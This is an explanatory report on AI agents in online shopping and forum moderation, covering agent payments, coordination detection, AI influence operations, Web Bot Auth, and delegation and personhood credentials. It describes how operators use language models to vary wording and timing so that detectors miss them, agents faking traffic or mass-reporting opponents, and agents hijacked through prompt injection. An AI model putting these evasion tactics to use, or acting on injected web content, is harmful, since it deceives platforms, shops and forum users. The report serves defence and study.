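The schemes may become more alike. Mastercard says Verifiable Intent can work with other payment networks. Adams (2026) reports in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* that Visa and Mastercard are working with the payments company Ant International on a shared protocol for identifying agents. With a shared protocol, the kitchen shop would not need to support several systems for what may be a handful of orders.

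### Adoption in late 2026

Agents were making real purchases through the card schemes by 2026, but much of the published evidence consists of single examples. In March, an agent used a live Banco Santander Visa card to buy a book without manual input from the customer. Santander called it Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an agent, according to Callsign (2026), a company that sells identity checks to banks. Trusted Agents' *The Agentic Shift* describes another first for Santander, in which an agent bought a T-shirt through Mastercard Agent Pay within preset limits. ING demonstrated an assistant buying concert tickets in Amsterdam, but the customer chose the tickets and approved the purchase.

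By 2 July, Visa had announced live purchases by agents at merchants across Europe. An industry specialist told Payments Dive that people mostly used agent payments for cheap, repeat purchases at large retailers, and for subscriptions and bills. These orders are relatively easy to score for fraud because the shop already knows the customer and what she buys.

In October, Meta said that shopping was the most common use of its agent, Muse, and that purchases averaged more than $200, according to *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026). A $200 order exposes a shop to a much larger loss than a packet of coffee filters does. Meta's average doesn't show how many purchases Muse made or how many went through one of the three schemes, so we can't use it to judge how widely shops and customers have adopted them.

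PPC Land reports that only a small number of sites had implemented Google's related shopping standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, months after its launch in January 2026.

Customer reluctance may be the main limit on the growth of purchases by agents. Mastercard found that only one in ten consumers would let an agent complete a purchase on its own, while Morgan Stanley, as cited in American Banker, expects nearly half of online shoppers to delegate purchases to agents by 2030. The two figures are compatible if many of those shoppers still want to approve the final payment. Their approval would also give shops the confirmation they increasingly need for fraud scoring.

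## Moderating posts, votes and coordinated accounts

A week after her kettle arrives, the customer returns to the shop's forum to review it. Other reviews there may be honest, paid for, or written by one operator with 50 accounts. Language models can write convincing reviews with almost no effort, so moderators now depend more on spotting accounts that work together. But agents can make those accounts look less alike.

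### What moderators do

Moderation usually starts with a filter that scores each new post on how likely it is to be spam or abuse. The forum publishes posts with low scores, removes those with high scores and passes the rest to a person. Filters can catch a threat or a link to a fake shop because the problem is in the text. But the text of a kettle review such as "It boils quickly and the handle stays cool" breaks no rule, even if the manufacturer paid for 50 versions of it.

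Moderators look for accounts that pretend to be independent while working together. One fake review barely changes a product's rating, so a campaign needs many accounts, and similarities among them may reveal the coordination.

The rest of the work comes from users, who report posts they object to and appeal when they lose a post or an account. On Reddit, a network of forums called subreddits, volunteers do much of this work. They made more than 52 percent of post and comment removals in the second half of 2025, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026).

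### How coordination detection works

Platforms generally look for activity so similar across accounts that it is unlikely to be independent, as Schroeder, Cha and colleagues explain in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026). The accounts may share wording, timing or targets, meaning the posts they reply to, vote on or link to. A simple detector could work like this:

1. It records what each account posted, when, and which targets it chose.
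2. It scores how similar each pair of accounts is.
3. It compares that score with the similarity normally found between honest users who have the same interests.
4. It links the pairs that are far too similar and looks for groups among them.

Suppose a forum gets 1,000 new threads a week and each member votes in 20. If members chose threads at random, two of them would have 0.4 threads in common on average (20 × 20 ÷ 1,000). The chance that they would share eight or more is less than one in a billion. A forum with 10,000 members has about 50 million pairs, and probably none of them would share that many by chance.

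Real members may vote alike because they share interests. Two people who restore old espresso machines, for example, may vote in the same threads every week. A detector therefore has to give a shared vote in a popular thread much less weight than one in a thread that hardly anybody opened.

The timing of its articles exposed a network of about 70 fake news sites. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) traces the sites to a French advertising agency that used Claude to rewrite political stories for paying clients. The agency adjusted the tone of each article for a different region, but on 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. The network also had more than 250 commenting accounts on X, most of them created in the same two months.

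Shared targets can link accounts that post further apart in time. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of X accounts, one criticising American tariffs and the other falsely claiming that hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data. Accounts from both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours. OpenAI found that every account quoting that post looked fake, so the overlap was much stronger evidence of a link than it would have been on a post with thousands of genuine replies.

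### What varied wording and timing hide

A detector that compares wording works badly when a model can write the same opinion 50 different ways. Anthropic found an operator in Kenya who asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 political posts and told it to make them look spontaneous. A platform linked to an Istanbul technology company ran about 1,000 fake X accounts aimed at Malaysian voters, and made each account act like an ordinary user's for a while before using it. Schroeder and colleagues expect that accounts using each community's slang and posting at irregular times will defeat detectors that look for synchronized activity.

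A campaign's targets are harder to vary than its wording because every account has to promote the same product or politician. Votes have no wording to vary. An operator could have only a tenth of its accounts vote on each post, which would leave fewer overlaps between accounts, but it would then need ten times as many accounts to cast the same number of votes. Raising the price of fake accounts therefore also makes coordination more expensive to hide.

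Operators don't always try to hide coordination between accounts. On 4 June 2026, accounts in a campaign that Anthropic attributes to officials of the United Arab Emirates posted near-identical graphics under one hashtag, although the operator had a language model available. Investigators are most likely to catch careless operators, so published cases probably make coordination look easier to detect than it is.

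Delegated agents cause the opposite error, as they do at sign-up. If 200 customers ask the same cloud agent to review their kettles, a coordination detector could mistake their accounts for one operator's. The shop can check its sales records to see who bought a kettle. A political forum has no such records, and people who campaign together in good faith also post in bursts about the same things. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that such movements are difficult to distinguish from malicious networks, and they expect attackers to copy the statistical patterns of genuine movements.

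### AI swarms: the forecast and the cases

The January 2026 *Science* article by Schroeder and colleagues is the best-known warning about coordinated agents. It defines a malicious AI swarm by five properties. Most of its claims about harm to democracy are explicitly conditional, so this table compares its definition with cases investigators have seen, all from Anthropic's September 2026 report.

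| Property of a swarm | Closest documented case |
|---|---|
| Keeps lasting identities and memory | An Iranian opposition network gave a shared agent long-term memory files |
| Coordinates while varying tone and content | The French agency rewrote the same stories for opposing audiences |
| Adapts in real time to people's responses | The Iranian network's agent held live chats while posing as a real activist |
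| Needs little human oversight | One man's software in Bangladesh produced fake news in fixed batches |
| Works across platforms | Several operations did this |

The Iranian network, which Anthropic links to the exiled People's Mojahedin Organization, came closest to the full definition. Its agent read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to learn his style, then talked politics with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an agent. But the network also had paid media staff, and a committee approved its content. Adapting to one person in a chat is also much easier than adjusting a thousand accounts together.

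Other parts of the forecast are not yet supported by any case. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that one operator could run thousands of personas, test millions of small variations and spread the versions that work best. In a test summarised in hugobowne's *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, Anthropic's model Mythos Preview still needed substantial human direction and couldn't manage a network of personas effectively by itself. Developers have since released stronger models, so these limits may already be out of date.

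Posting more does not necessarily bring more influence. The *Science* article reports that when Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts around the 2016 US election, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to human operators being costly and slow, limits that AI would reduce. That is plausible, but an operation that posts a hundred times as much could still reach mostly people who already agree with it.

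### When the model chooses what to like

In 2025, Anthropic banned a customer who was using Claude to run more than 100 social media accounts for paying political clients. Claude wrote posts and chose when each account should comment on, like or share genuine users' posts. The AI Incident Database quotes Anthropic as saying Claude was "deciding what actions social media bot accounts should take" based on their political personas.

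A script that makes 100 accounts like the same post leaves a cluster that is easy to detect. A model can instead have each account behave as its persona would, so one likes a football result while another argues about taxes. The client's message appears only occasionally. It is unclear how much this helped the accounts avoid detection.

Banning a group from one AI service didn't necessarily stop it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links the operation to a group that OpenAI had removed from its service the year before. The group had apparently moved to another company's model.

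In OpenAI's other published cases, models mostly wrote text for people to use. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian-linked network that had ChatGPT write batches of short comments, which appeared under various accounts on X and Telegram. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes another Russian campaign, which promoted a sham think tank. ChatGPT wrote many of the campaign's social media posts, but 34 of the 36 website articles that OpenAI checked were copies of other people's work.

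Few people engaged with most of this material. Anthropic found that, of the nine operations in its September report, those with the widest genuine reach used state media. For example, a Russian operator supplied scripts to a state radio station in the Central African Republic, and coordination detection on social media doesn't cover radio broadcasts.

However, the low engagement isn't strong evidence that such campaigns fail. Anthropic stopped some before they could find an audience, and it can't see what happens to content once it leaves Claude. An operator running an open model on their own computers wouldn't appear in either company's reports.

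### Fake visits from social media

Some agents fake popularity without posting or voting. HUMAN Security examined traffic from copies of the open-source agent OpenClaw whose owners had left the control interfaces exposed to the internet. Some of these copies visited websites through links falsely labeled as coming from social media.

These labels, known as UTM parameters, are short pieces of text at the end of a link that let a website's analytics record where a visitor came from. If the kitchen shop pays a promoter for every visitor from a social media post, an agent can open the shop's page 5,000 times using a link with that post's label. The post then looks very successful to the shop, which may pay for more posts like it.

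The shop can uncover the fraud fairly easily by comparing its visits with the social network's own count of clicks, or by noticing that none of the 5,000 visitors bought anything. HUMAN Security didn't report how many agents did this, and exposed copies of OpenClaw may not be typical of the rest. An attacker could produce the same visits with a much simpler bot, because a UTM label is only text.

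### The University of Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a subreddit where people invite others to argue against their opinions, to measure how persuasive a language model could be. The experiment was also an unintended test of Reddit's ability to detect fake accounts, and an unusual one because the researchers knew how many there were.

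*Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the researchers started with 34 accounts. Within two weeks, 21 had received shadow bans, which hid their posts from everyone else. The other 13 kept posting. Moderators found out only when the researchers told them, and Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said that Reddit hadn't known either (404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*).

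Reddit banned 21 of the 34 accounts, or 62 percent. With so few accounts, the true rate for accounts like these could be anywhere from about 45 to 76 percent, and the range should be wider still because one team ran them all. It is also unclear why Reddit banned the 21. It may have reacted to signs of bulk registration without noticing anything about their comments.

The surviving accounts posted at a human pace. Together they made 10 to 15 comments a day, or about one each, in a subreddit that gets around 7,000 a day. A rate limit would not have affected them. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments in all, which earned 137 "deltas", the mark users give to someone who has changed their view, or about one for every 13 comments.

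Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers checked each comment before posting it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI-written text can pass in a well-moderated forum, but it provides little evidence about agents that run accounts unattended. A person can easily read 15 comments a day, but an operator who wanted to post 15,000 would have to hire staff or skip the reading, and Reddit would have many more similarities to find.

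The researchers learned this by deceiving people on sensitive subjects. One account posed as a rape victim, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators said they would have refused permission. The researchers later decided not to publish their results. A more acceptable way for a platform to get the same information could be to run test accounts in forums whose members had agreed to take part.

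### Reddit's defences in 2026

Reddit has become more attractive to marketers because chatbots often cite it. The Star describes a growing business called generative engine optimisation, in which agencies plant posts and comments that ChatGPT or Gemini might later repeat as genuine opinion. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company offers this service, said ChatGPT had cited some posts within a day of their creation. Reddit later removed some of those posts. She keeps publishing so there is always something new to cite.

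Moderators find these campaigns hard to identify. In Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search*, moderators of a health forum say that many suspect accounts have established posting histories and that some may belong to real people paid to take part. "A lot of it has become pattern recognition," one said.

Reddit now looks for suspicious signs as soon as someone creates an account. It also uses language models to find what it calls "highly subtle, coordinated patterns of fake behavior" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*). If an account seems automated, Reddit asks for proof that a person is behind it.

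Such a check should stop an account that nobody is watching. It is less effective against an agency whose employees can pass the check and then let an agent resume posting, or against someone paid to post. Requiring a personhood credential for each account would at least limit how many accounts an employee could verify. The check also interrupts honest people who let an agent post for them.

### What Reddit's numbers leave out

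In July 2026, Reddit said that its automated systems were blocking 23 million views of spam a day, catching about 25,000 posts and comments, and cancelling nearly 2 million fake votes. It also said users saw 20 percent less spam in the first quarter of the year.

Reports of these figures differ. The Star and Hutchinson compare the 20 percent fall with the previous year, while Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* compares it with the previous three months. The difference is large, because a 20 percent fall every quarter would compound to 59 percent in a year. PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* gives the number of blocked views as "up to" 23 million, so it may be a peak rather than an average. Hutchinson interprets the number of blocked views as a significant increase in fake activity, but Reddit told reporters it was finding more of this activity mainly because its tools had improved.

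Reddit users created 2.2 billion posts and comments in the second half of 2025, or about 12 million a day. Catching 25,000 of them a day as spam would be roughly one in 480. That could mean that Reddit has very little spam or that it finds very little of it, and a count of the spam it missed would help show which.

A rise in the number caught is equally ambiguous. In this made-up example, a forum catches 20,000 spam posts a day in the first year and 25,000 in the second:

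| | Spam posted a day | Caught | Missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 40,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| Second year, if spam stays level | 40,000 | 25,000 | 15,000 | 63% |
| Second year, if spam grows by half | 60,000 | 25,000 | 35,000 | 42% |

The forum could report the same 25,000 in both versions of the second year, even though users would see far more spam in one than in the other.

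The fall in exposure is more useful, since it concerns what people see. But Reddit can only measure exposure to spam that it eventually recognises. If marketers switch from crude advertisements to convincing personal stories, measured exposure falls even when users see just as much marketing. The count of 2 million cancelled votes has the same limitation, because a fake vote that Reddit doesn't recognise counts as a real one.

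Moderators were worried about AI-generated content before the current agents existed. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023) interviewed 15 of them for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, a title taken from one of the interviews.

A platform could estimate how much spam it misses by having people check a random sample of published posts. If they checked 10,000 posts on Reddit and found 20 spam posts, Reddit would be missing about 24,000 a day, and its catch rate would be roughly half. This works for obvious spam, but a reader can't tell whether an ordinary opinion about a kettle came from a customer or an agency. To estimate how many of those posts it misses, the platform would need test accounts. Schroeder and colleagues suggest simulating a social network, releasing AI agents into it and seeing which ones the detectors find. Simulations give an exact count, but only for the tactics their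 designers thought to include.

### When reports outpace reviewers

Whatever the filters can't decide goes to people, and their time is limited. Suppose a forum has ten reviewers who each handle 120 cases a day, or 1,200 in total. With 1,000 reports a day, they finish every evening with time to spare. If reports rise to 1,300, the backlog changes by:

1,300 − (10 × 120) = 100 cases a day

After 30 days, 3,000 cases are waiting. If the team reviews cases in order, a new report then takes two and a half days to reach a reviewer. By that time, most of the people who would see a harmful post have probably already seen it.

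Reports rose by only 30 percent, but the backlog persists because the team has so little spare capacity. With one more reviewer, the team could handle 1,320 cases a day and would clear the backlog in 150 days. With two more, it would take about three weeks.

Agents can add to the moderation queue by posting more material for people to report and by filing reports and appeals themselves. Moderators usually expect reports and appeals to take a person some effort. Schroeder and colleagues warn that a swarm of agents could falsely report its opponents. If a forum automatically hid any post after ten reports, such a swarm could easily silence people.

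Grouping reports by post helps with this. If the 300 extra reports concern only 30 posts, reviewers have 1,030 decisions to make and no backlog forms. The forum can also give more weight to users whose past reports were correct, and review fast-spreading posts first. None of this helps if an agent uses 300 new accounts to report 300 different posts, so a forum may also want to limit how often new members can report.

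### Fast removals and wrongful bans

Automated moderation can clear many of these cases. If a model handled 40 percent of the 1,300 reports, the ten reviewers would have 780 left and enough time for 420 appeals. Reddit's systems now act on hate and violence in English posts within five seconds of detecting them, down from hours, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026). Engadget reports that users' exposure to harmful content fell by more than 40 percent.

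Faster removal means fewer people see a harmful post. If 600 people an hour would see a threat, it reaches 1,800 people in three hours but only about one in five seconds. However, the five seconds begin when Reddit detects the post, so a post that goes unnoticed for a day still stays up for a day. Coordinated marketing is also harder to detect than hate speech, because a single post may contain no evidence of coordination until several accounts have repeated its message.

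Speed also makes mistakes take effect sooner. Nobody outside Reddit knows how often its systems remove legitimate posts, but wrongly removing even 0.1 percent of its 12 million daily posts and comments would mean 12,000 mistakes a day, nearly half the number of spam posts the systems catch. If one in ten of those authors appealed, reviewing the 1,200 appeals would take a ten-person team a full day. A person who loses an account may also lose years of history and their friends on the forum, while an operator with automated accounts can simply open another.

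Kevin Rose founded Digg, an older competitor of Reddit, and planned to relaunch it with a similar division of labour. Alexis Ohanian, a Reddit co-founder who backed the relaunch, said that "AI should handle the grunt work" so that people could focus on building communities (Columbia Journalism Review's *New Digg using AI for community moderation*). Digg closed in 2026, but that alone doesn't show whether AI moderation worked or whether agents contributed to the closure.

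Obvious spam suits this arrangement because a reviewer can usually correct a wrong decision easily by rereading the post. Bans for coordination are harder to correct. The evidence against the kettle customer would be that her review resembles 49 others, and she can't see those accounts or prove that she has nothing to do with them. A reviewer has to look at the whole group, which takes much longer than the four minutes available for each case when handling 120 in an eight-hour day. The shop can leave her review up but exclude it from the kettle's average rating until a reviewer has checked her order.

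## Verifying an agent's identity and its user's permission

A shop would have to guess much less if agents could prove who operates them and what their users asked for. Most agents currently give at most a name, and attackers copy the names of well-known AI crawlers because some sites exempt those crawlers from their usual checks.

### Copied names

Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* describes more than 6 million requests that carried the names of AI crawlers while searching for private files, including credentials and the configuration files where developers often keep passwords. A genuine crawler has no use for those files, so these impostors were fairly easy to recognise from their requests. An impostor that only read product pages would be much harder to spot.

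In *81.8% Of My 'AI Assistant' Traffic Was Fake*, Forrester (2026) examined the logs of a new website and found that most visits made in the name of AI assistants were fake. The fake share was even higher for visits made in the name of Googlebot, Google's search crawler. A new site gets few genuine visits, so impostors probably make up a smaller share of such visits at an established online shop.

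A website can also choose what to show visitors based on the names they declare. WorkOS's *TIME serves bots a different website* (2026) describes a test in which one computer requested the same TIME health article repeatedly, changing only the declared name. It received a page of about 303 kilobytes when it claimed to be Chrome, Safari or Googlebot, but 13 kilobytes of plain text when it claimed to be any of three AI crawlers. TIME also logs each reading by a bot as an advertising impression it can bill for, so unless it checks the visits some other way, it could bill advertisers for visits made under a false name.

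Checking a visitor's network address catches many impostors, but addresses can be misleading too. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that a company renting cloud servers uses its provider's addresses, which makes it hard to tell whose traffic they carry. Dedicated addresses are slow and expensive to buy, and may come with a bad reputation from a previous owner.

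### Four separate questions

Even a perfect check of the name would answer only one of the questions a shop might ask about an agent.

| Question | Possible evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Which company operates this agent? | A Web Bot Auth signature | Who is using it, and for what |
| Which user is it serving? | A login, or an ID from the operator | Whether she asked for this action |
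| What did she allow? | A delegation credential | Whether she also controls 20 other accounts |
| Does a unique person stand behind the account? | A personhood credential | Who she is, and what she allowed |

A ticket scalper with 20 accounts could answer the first three questions honestly. The agent comes from a respectable company, each account belongs to one of its subscribers, and each subscriber gave the agent permission to buy two tickets. Only the fourth answer would reveal that all 20 subscribers are the same person.

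Conversely, a personhood credential could show that one real customer opened an account at the kitchen shop, but a thief's agent might be using that account now. None of the four answers shows whether a visit will do harm. In *Intent, Not Identity*, Reyzelman (2026) compares knowing an agent's identity to knowing who is knocking, which doesn't settle whether to open the door.

### How Web Bot Auth works

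Web Bot Auth replaces the name with a digital signature. It uses the same kind of key pair as a passkey, but here the agent's operator holds the private key and signs each request with it. Meunier, who works at Cloudflare, and Major, who works at Google, wrote the current draft of the standard. When an agent opens the kettle page, the process goes like this:

1. The operator has already published its public keys at a fixed location on its own website. OpenAI, for example, publishes the keys for ChatGPT agent on ChatGPT's domain.
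2. The agent's software chooses which parts of the request to sign. They must include the shop's domain and the location of the operator's keys.
3. It adds the time of signing, an expiry time and a label identifying the key, then signs everything with the private key.
4. It sends the request with three extra headers, which contain the signature, a list of what it covers, and the location of the keys.
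5. The shop fetches the public keys from that location and keeps a copy for later visits. A company such as Cloudflare can do this on the shop's behalf.
6. The shop checks the signature with the right key and confirms that it hasn't expired.

An impostor can put OpenAI's domain in the headers, but without OpenAI's private key it can't produce a signature that passes the check. The shop must look up each key by both its label and the domain that published it. If it used the label alone, it could accept a signature made with an attacker's key and attribute the visit to OpenAI, and OpenAI would be unable to notice.

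A check can also fail for innocent reasons, such as the operator's website being down. Meunier and Major's June 2026 version therefore distinguishes a wrong signature from one the shop couldn't check. It advises sites to treat an unchecked signature as one signal among several, and to handle the visit as they would have without the signature.

### What the signature covers

A signature protects only the parts of a request that it covers. If it covers the shop's domain but not the particular page, someone who obtains a signed request can attach its signature to other requests to the same shop until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours, which could still give a thief most of a day to use the signature. Signing the page's address as well would limit reuse to that page. Adding a random number that works only once would prevent reuse altogether,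 provided the shop keeps a record of the numbers already used.

The signature doesn't cover the body of a request, which might contain the delivery address for an order, unless the operator adds a digest of it. Without the digest, a dishonest company relaying traffic between the agent and the shop could change the address without invalidating the signature. Meunier and Major made the digest optional because most automated requests only fetch a page, and it would slow down the others. The kitchen shop could reasonably accept requests for product pages without a digest but require one at checkout.

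### Valid signatures on harmful visits

Someone who steals an operator's private key can sign requests that every site will accept. The operator can recover by publishing a new key and removing the old one. Sites still recognise the operator because they identify it by where it publishes its keys, not by any one key. But a site that refreshes its copy of the keys once a day could keep accepting the stolen key for up to a day after the operator removes it.

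An attacker who hijacks an agent through prompt injection on a web page doesn't need to steal a signing key, because the operator's software signs the harmful request like any other. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) recommends that services set their own limits even for signed agents, since a hijacked agent won't keep to its user's instructions.

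A dishonest user can also use a signed agent. Akamai gives the example of someone who tricks an agent into logging in through several accounts and buying up products during a sale. The shop can identify and block the agent's operator, but that also blocks every honest customer who uses the agent. Cloudflare's documentation on signed agents calls this problem "transitive trust", because a shop may trust the operator without trusting everyone who uses its software.

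In November 2026, Cloudflare introduced a partial remedy called a "Hashed User ID" (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). This scrambled label for each user lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. If one of 200 customers using a cloud agent is buying up all the kettles, the shop can block that customer and keep serving the other 199. But the label is tied to an account, so the abuser may come back with a new subscription.

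Identifying the operator can be complicated when an agent rents a remote browser from a company such as Browserbase, an arrangement Cloudflare's *The age of agents* mentions. In Meunier and Major's June version, the agent and the browser company can each sign the request. The two signatures show that both took part, but not that the agent's owner authorised the browser company to act for it.

### Who signs in late 2026

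Web Bot Auth is in use but unfinished. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, approved a working group that October. According to the charter in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, the group planned to submit its main specifications for approval in April 2026. It didn't adopt Meunier and Major's draft until 1 September, so the standard is well behind schedule.

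Several large operators have started signing anyway:

| Operator | What it signs |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Most ChatGPT agent sessions |
| Meta | A small share of requests from Muse and one search crawler |
| Google | Requests from some agents on its own infrastructure, as a test |
| Shopify | Its own bots and agents |

Meta started signing requests from its Muse agent around 12 October without announcing it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Jérôme Segura of DataDome noticed the signatures. The security vendor CHEQ says that Google began signing requests from its bots and crawlers in June. That sounds broader than the limited test described in Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, which is the better source on Google's own traffic. Amazon wants to let each business that uses AgentCore, its service for running agents,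 sign separately so that sites can tell those businesses apart. Cloudflare notes that this still wouldn't identify individual users.

A shop that rejects every unsigned visit will turn away genuine agents, because some agents leave visits unsigned. At the signing rate Arkose measured for ChatGPT agent, the shop would reject about 22 of every 100 genuine sessions. For Muse, it would reject nearly all of them. For now, a valid signature is a good reason to believe an agent's name, but a missing one is weak evidence that the name is false.

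### Delegation credentials

An agent that logs in to a shop with its user's password appears to be the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends an access token that names both the user who gave permission and the agent acting on it.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller version called a delegation credential, which extends OAuth. It should let a website verify that the visitor is an AI agent acting for a particular user, and that the user has allowed it to do certain things. The credential can also describe the agent's abilities and limitations.

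Suppose the customer's kettle arrives with a dent, and she asks her agent to arrange an exchange. She logs in to the shop and signs a credential that lets this agent read one order and request one exchange for it until 6 p.m. on Friday. The shop then compares each request with the credential:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the kettle order | Allowed |
| Exchange the kettle | Allowed once |
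| Read her other orders | Refused, because she allowed only one |
| Change her delivery address | Refused, because she didn't allow it |
| Read the kettle order on Saturday | Refused, because the permission has expired |
| A different agent presents a copy of the credential | Refused, because its signature doesn't match |

She can also cancel the permission before Friday. If a web page hijacks the agent, the worst it can do at the shop is see one order and request one exchange she may not want.

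Describing what an agent can't do can matter as much as limiting its permissions. South and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a text-only agent to suggest diagnoses. The agent logs in as the doctor, and the patient portal gives it records that include a specialist's video assessment. It can't process the video, so it bases its diagnosis on the text alone, with a caveat that the doctor overlooks. If the agent's credential had specified that it couldn't use video, the portal could have requested that a person review the video.

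The hardest step may be turning an ordinary request into rules. South and colleagues suggest translating natural-language instructions into permissions that a computer can enforce and an auditor can inspect. But if a customer asks her agent to exchange a steel kettle for "something similar", she could mean another steel kettle, another kettle at the same price, or any appliance that boils water. The shop will enforce whichever rule the translation produces, even if it isn't what she meant.

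Delegation becomes more complicated when several people or programs share an agent. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as any one independent permission remains valid. If two partners authorise a household agent and one later withdraws permission, the agent can continue under the other's. That is sensible for a joint account, but it could surprise a partner who thought they had switched the agent off.

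Two copies of an agent might also ask for the exchange at the same moment. If the shop checks both requests before recording either, it will find one exchange available each time and send the customer two kettles. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes setting aside part of the user's allowance before approving an action, so that nothing is left for the second request. The same approach could enforce a limit on total spending, like those in the payment schemes.

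South and colleagues would let a delegation credential rely on something as simple as an email account, without establishing who the customer is offline. That is enough to arrange an exchange, but a person with ten email addresses could issue ten valid credentials, so counting credentials doesn't show how many people issued them.

### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing which one. The definition requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential and that the holder be able to use it under a different pseudonym at each website. Nobody should be able to link those pseudonyms, even if the websites and the issuer pool their records.

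Adler and colleagues argue that AI can't defeat a personhood credential system because it can't pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. Issuers would therefore include an offline step, such as checking a physical document or meeting the applicant. A government could offer one credential to each person with a tax number. Some related systems use biometrics instead, and *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study of how to design these credentials, describes one that relies on iris scans. Adler and colleagues say biometrics aren't necessary.

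The kitchen shop could use these credentials to allow one forum account per person:

1. The customer proves to an issuer that she is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. The issuer puts one on her phone, along with a secret number that only the phone knows.
2. When she joins the forum, her phone combines the secret with the forum's name to calculate a pseudonym.
3. The phone also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential without showing which credential it is.
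4. The forum checks the proof and makes sure no existing account uses that pseudonym.

In short form, the calculation is:

pseudonym = f(secret, website)

If she tries to open a second account, her phone produces the same pseudonym and the forum rejects the request. If the forum bans her, it can keep rejecting that pseudonym. At another website, her phone produces an unrelated pseudonym, so the two sites can't tell that they share a customer.

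This is stronger than Reddit's check for a human, because an agency would need 50 people's credentials to open 50 accounts.

The limit is looser if the forum accepts several issuers, because a person with credentials from three issuers could open three accounts. Adler and colleagues still favour having more than one, so that people can choose an issuer they trust and no single organisation controls access. Three accounts per person would be a minor problem for a forum that now faces groups of 50.

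### What if abusive agents don't sign?

Agents don't have to use any of these systems. Meunier and Major say that signing is optional for clients, and that their protocol is meant for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its old key location and set up a new one. The IETF working group's charter excludes detecting bots that don't take part.

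Supporters reply that honest operators have good reasons to sign. Slides on reCAPTCHA from an IETF meeting argue that agents are "guilty by association", because security systems connect automation with abuse, and that agents will need special treatment to succeed. According to CHEQ, signed bots already qualify for higher rate limits and certain actions on Shopify.

If most honest agents signed, the unsigned ones would also become easier to judge. Take 1,000 agent sessions with the same mix as Arkose's, 774 of them legitimate, and assume that the other 226 are abusive and never signed:

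| Legitimate sessions signed | Unsigned and legitimate | Unsigned and abusive | Legitimate share of unsigned sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3%, as Arkose found | 756 | 226 | 77% |
| 50% | 387 | 226 | 63% |
| 90% | 77 | 226 | 25% |

At today's level of adoption, signatures hardly help a shop decide how to treat unsigned sessions. At 90 percent adoption, three out of four unsigned sessions would be abusive. That could justify challenging them, but blocking them all would still turn away 77 legitimate sessions.

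Local agents may keep signing rates from getting that high. If a company put the same private key in every copy of a browser extension, someone would probably extract it and sign whatever they liked. Cloudflare's November paper mainly concerns remote agents, whose operators can keep their keys on their own servers.

For agents that never identify themselves, Loosemore recommends limiting the action instead. A service could cap spending, ask the customer again before doing anything unusual, send her a receipt, and let her undo the result. These measures work the same way whether a person, a signed agent or an undeclared agent is clicking.

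### Lending a credential

A personhood credential can't show that its holder is the one using it. The holder could let an agent post under her pseudonym all day, or rent her credential to a marketing agency.

A shop may not mind an agent posting for a verified customer. South and colleagues want websites to be able to admit agents acting for verified people, including people who can't or prefer not to do everything themselves. The shop can cap the number of posts per credential, so a customer with an agent can't post more than a customer without one. But labeling the agent's posts as written by a human would be a mistake.

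Renting is more serious. If people charged $20 to lend a credential, an agency that wanted 50 accounts on the kitchen shop's forum would pay $1,000, compared with $13 for 50 American phone codes at the average price. But the agency could use the same 50 credentials on 100 forums, which would bring the cost down to 20 cents per account, slightly less than a phone code.

The forums couldn't easily stop this by sharing bans, because the pseudonyms that protect honest users' privacy also prevent one forum from recognising a rented credential that another has banned.

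Adler and colleagues claim only that attackers would find it difficult to get many credentials, which is easier to defend. Even if accounts become very cheap, the agency can't have more accounts on a forum than it has credentials. If Microsoft had limited each person to one account, Storm-1152 would have needed to borrow credentials from roughly a tenth of the world's population to create its 750 million fake Microsoft accounts.

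### Who decides which agents are known

An agent doesn't need anyone's permission to publish a key and sign its requests. But a valid signature from an unfamiliar domain means little to a small shop, which will probably rely on someone else's list of reputable operators. Whoever keeps that list has a lot of influence over which agents can work.

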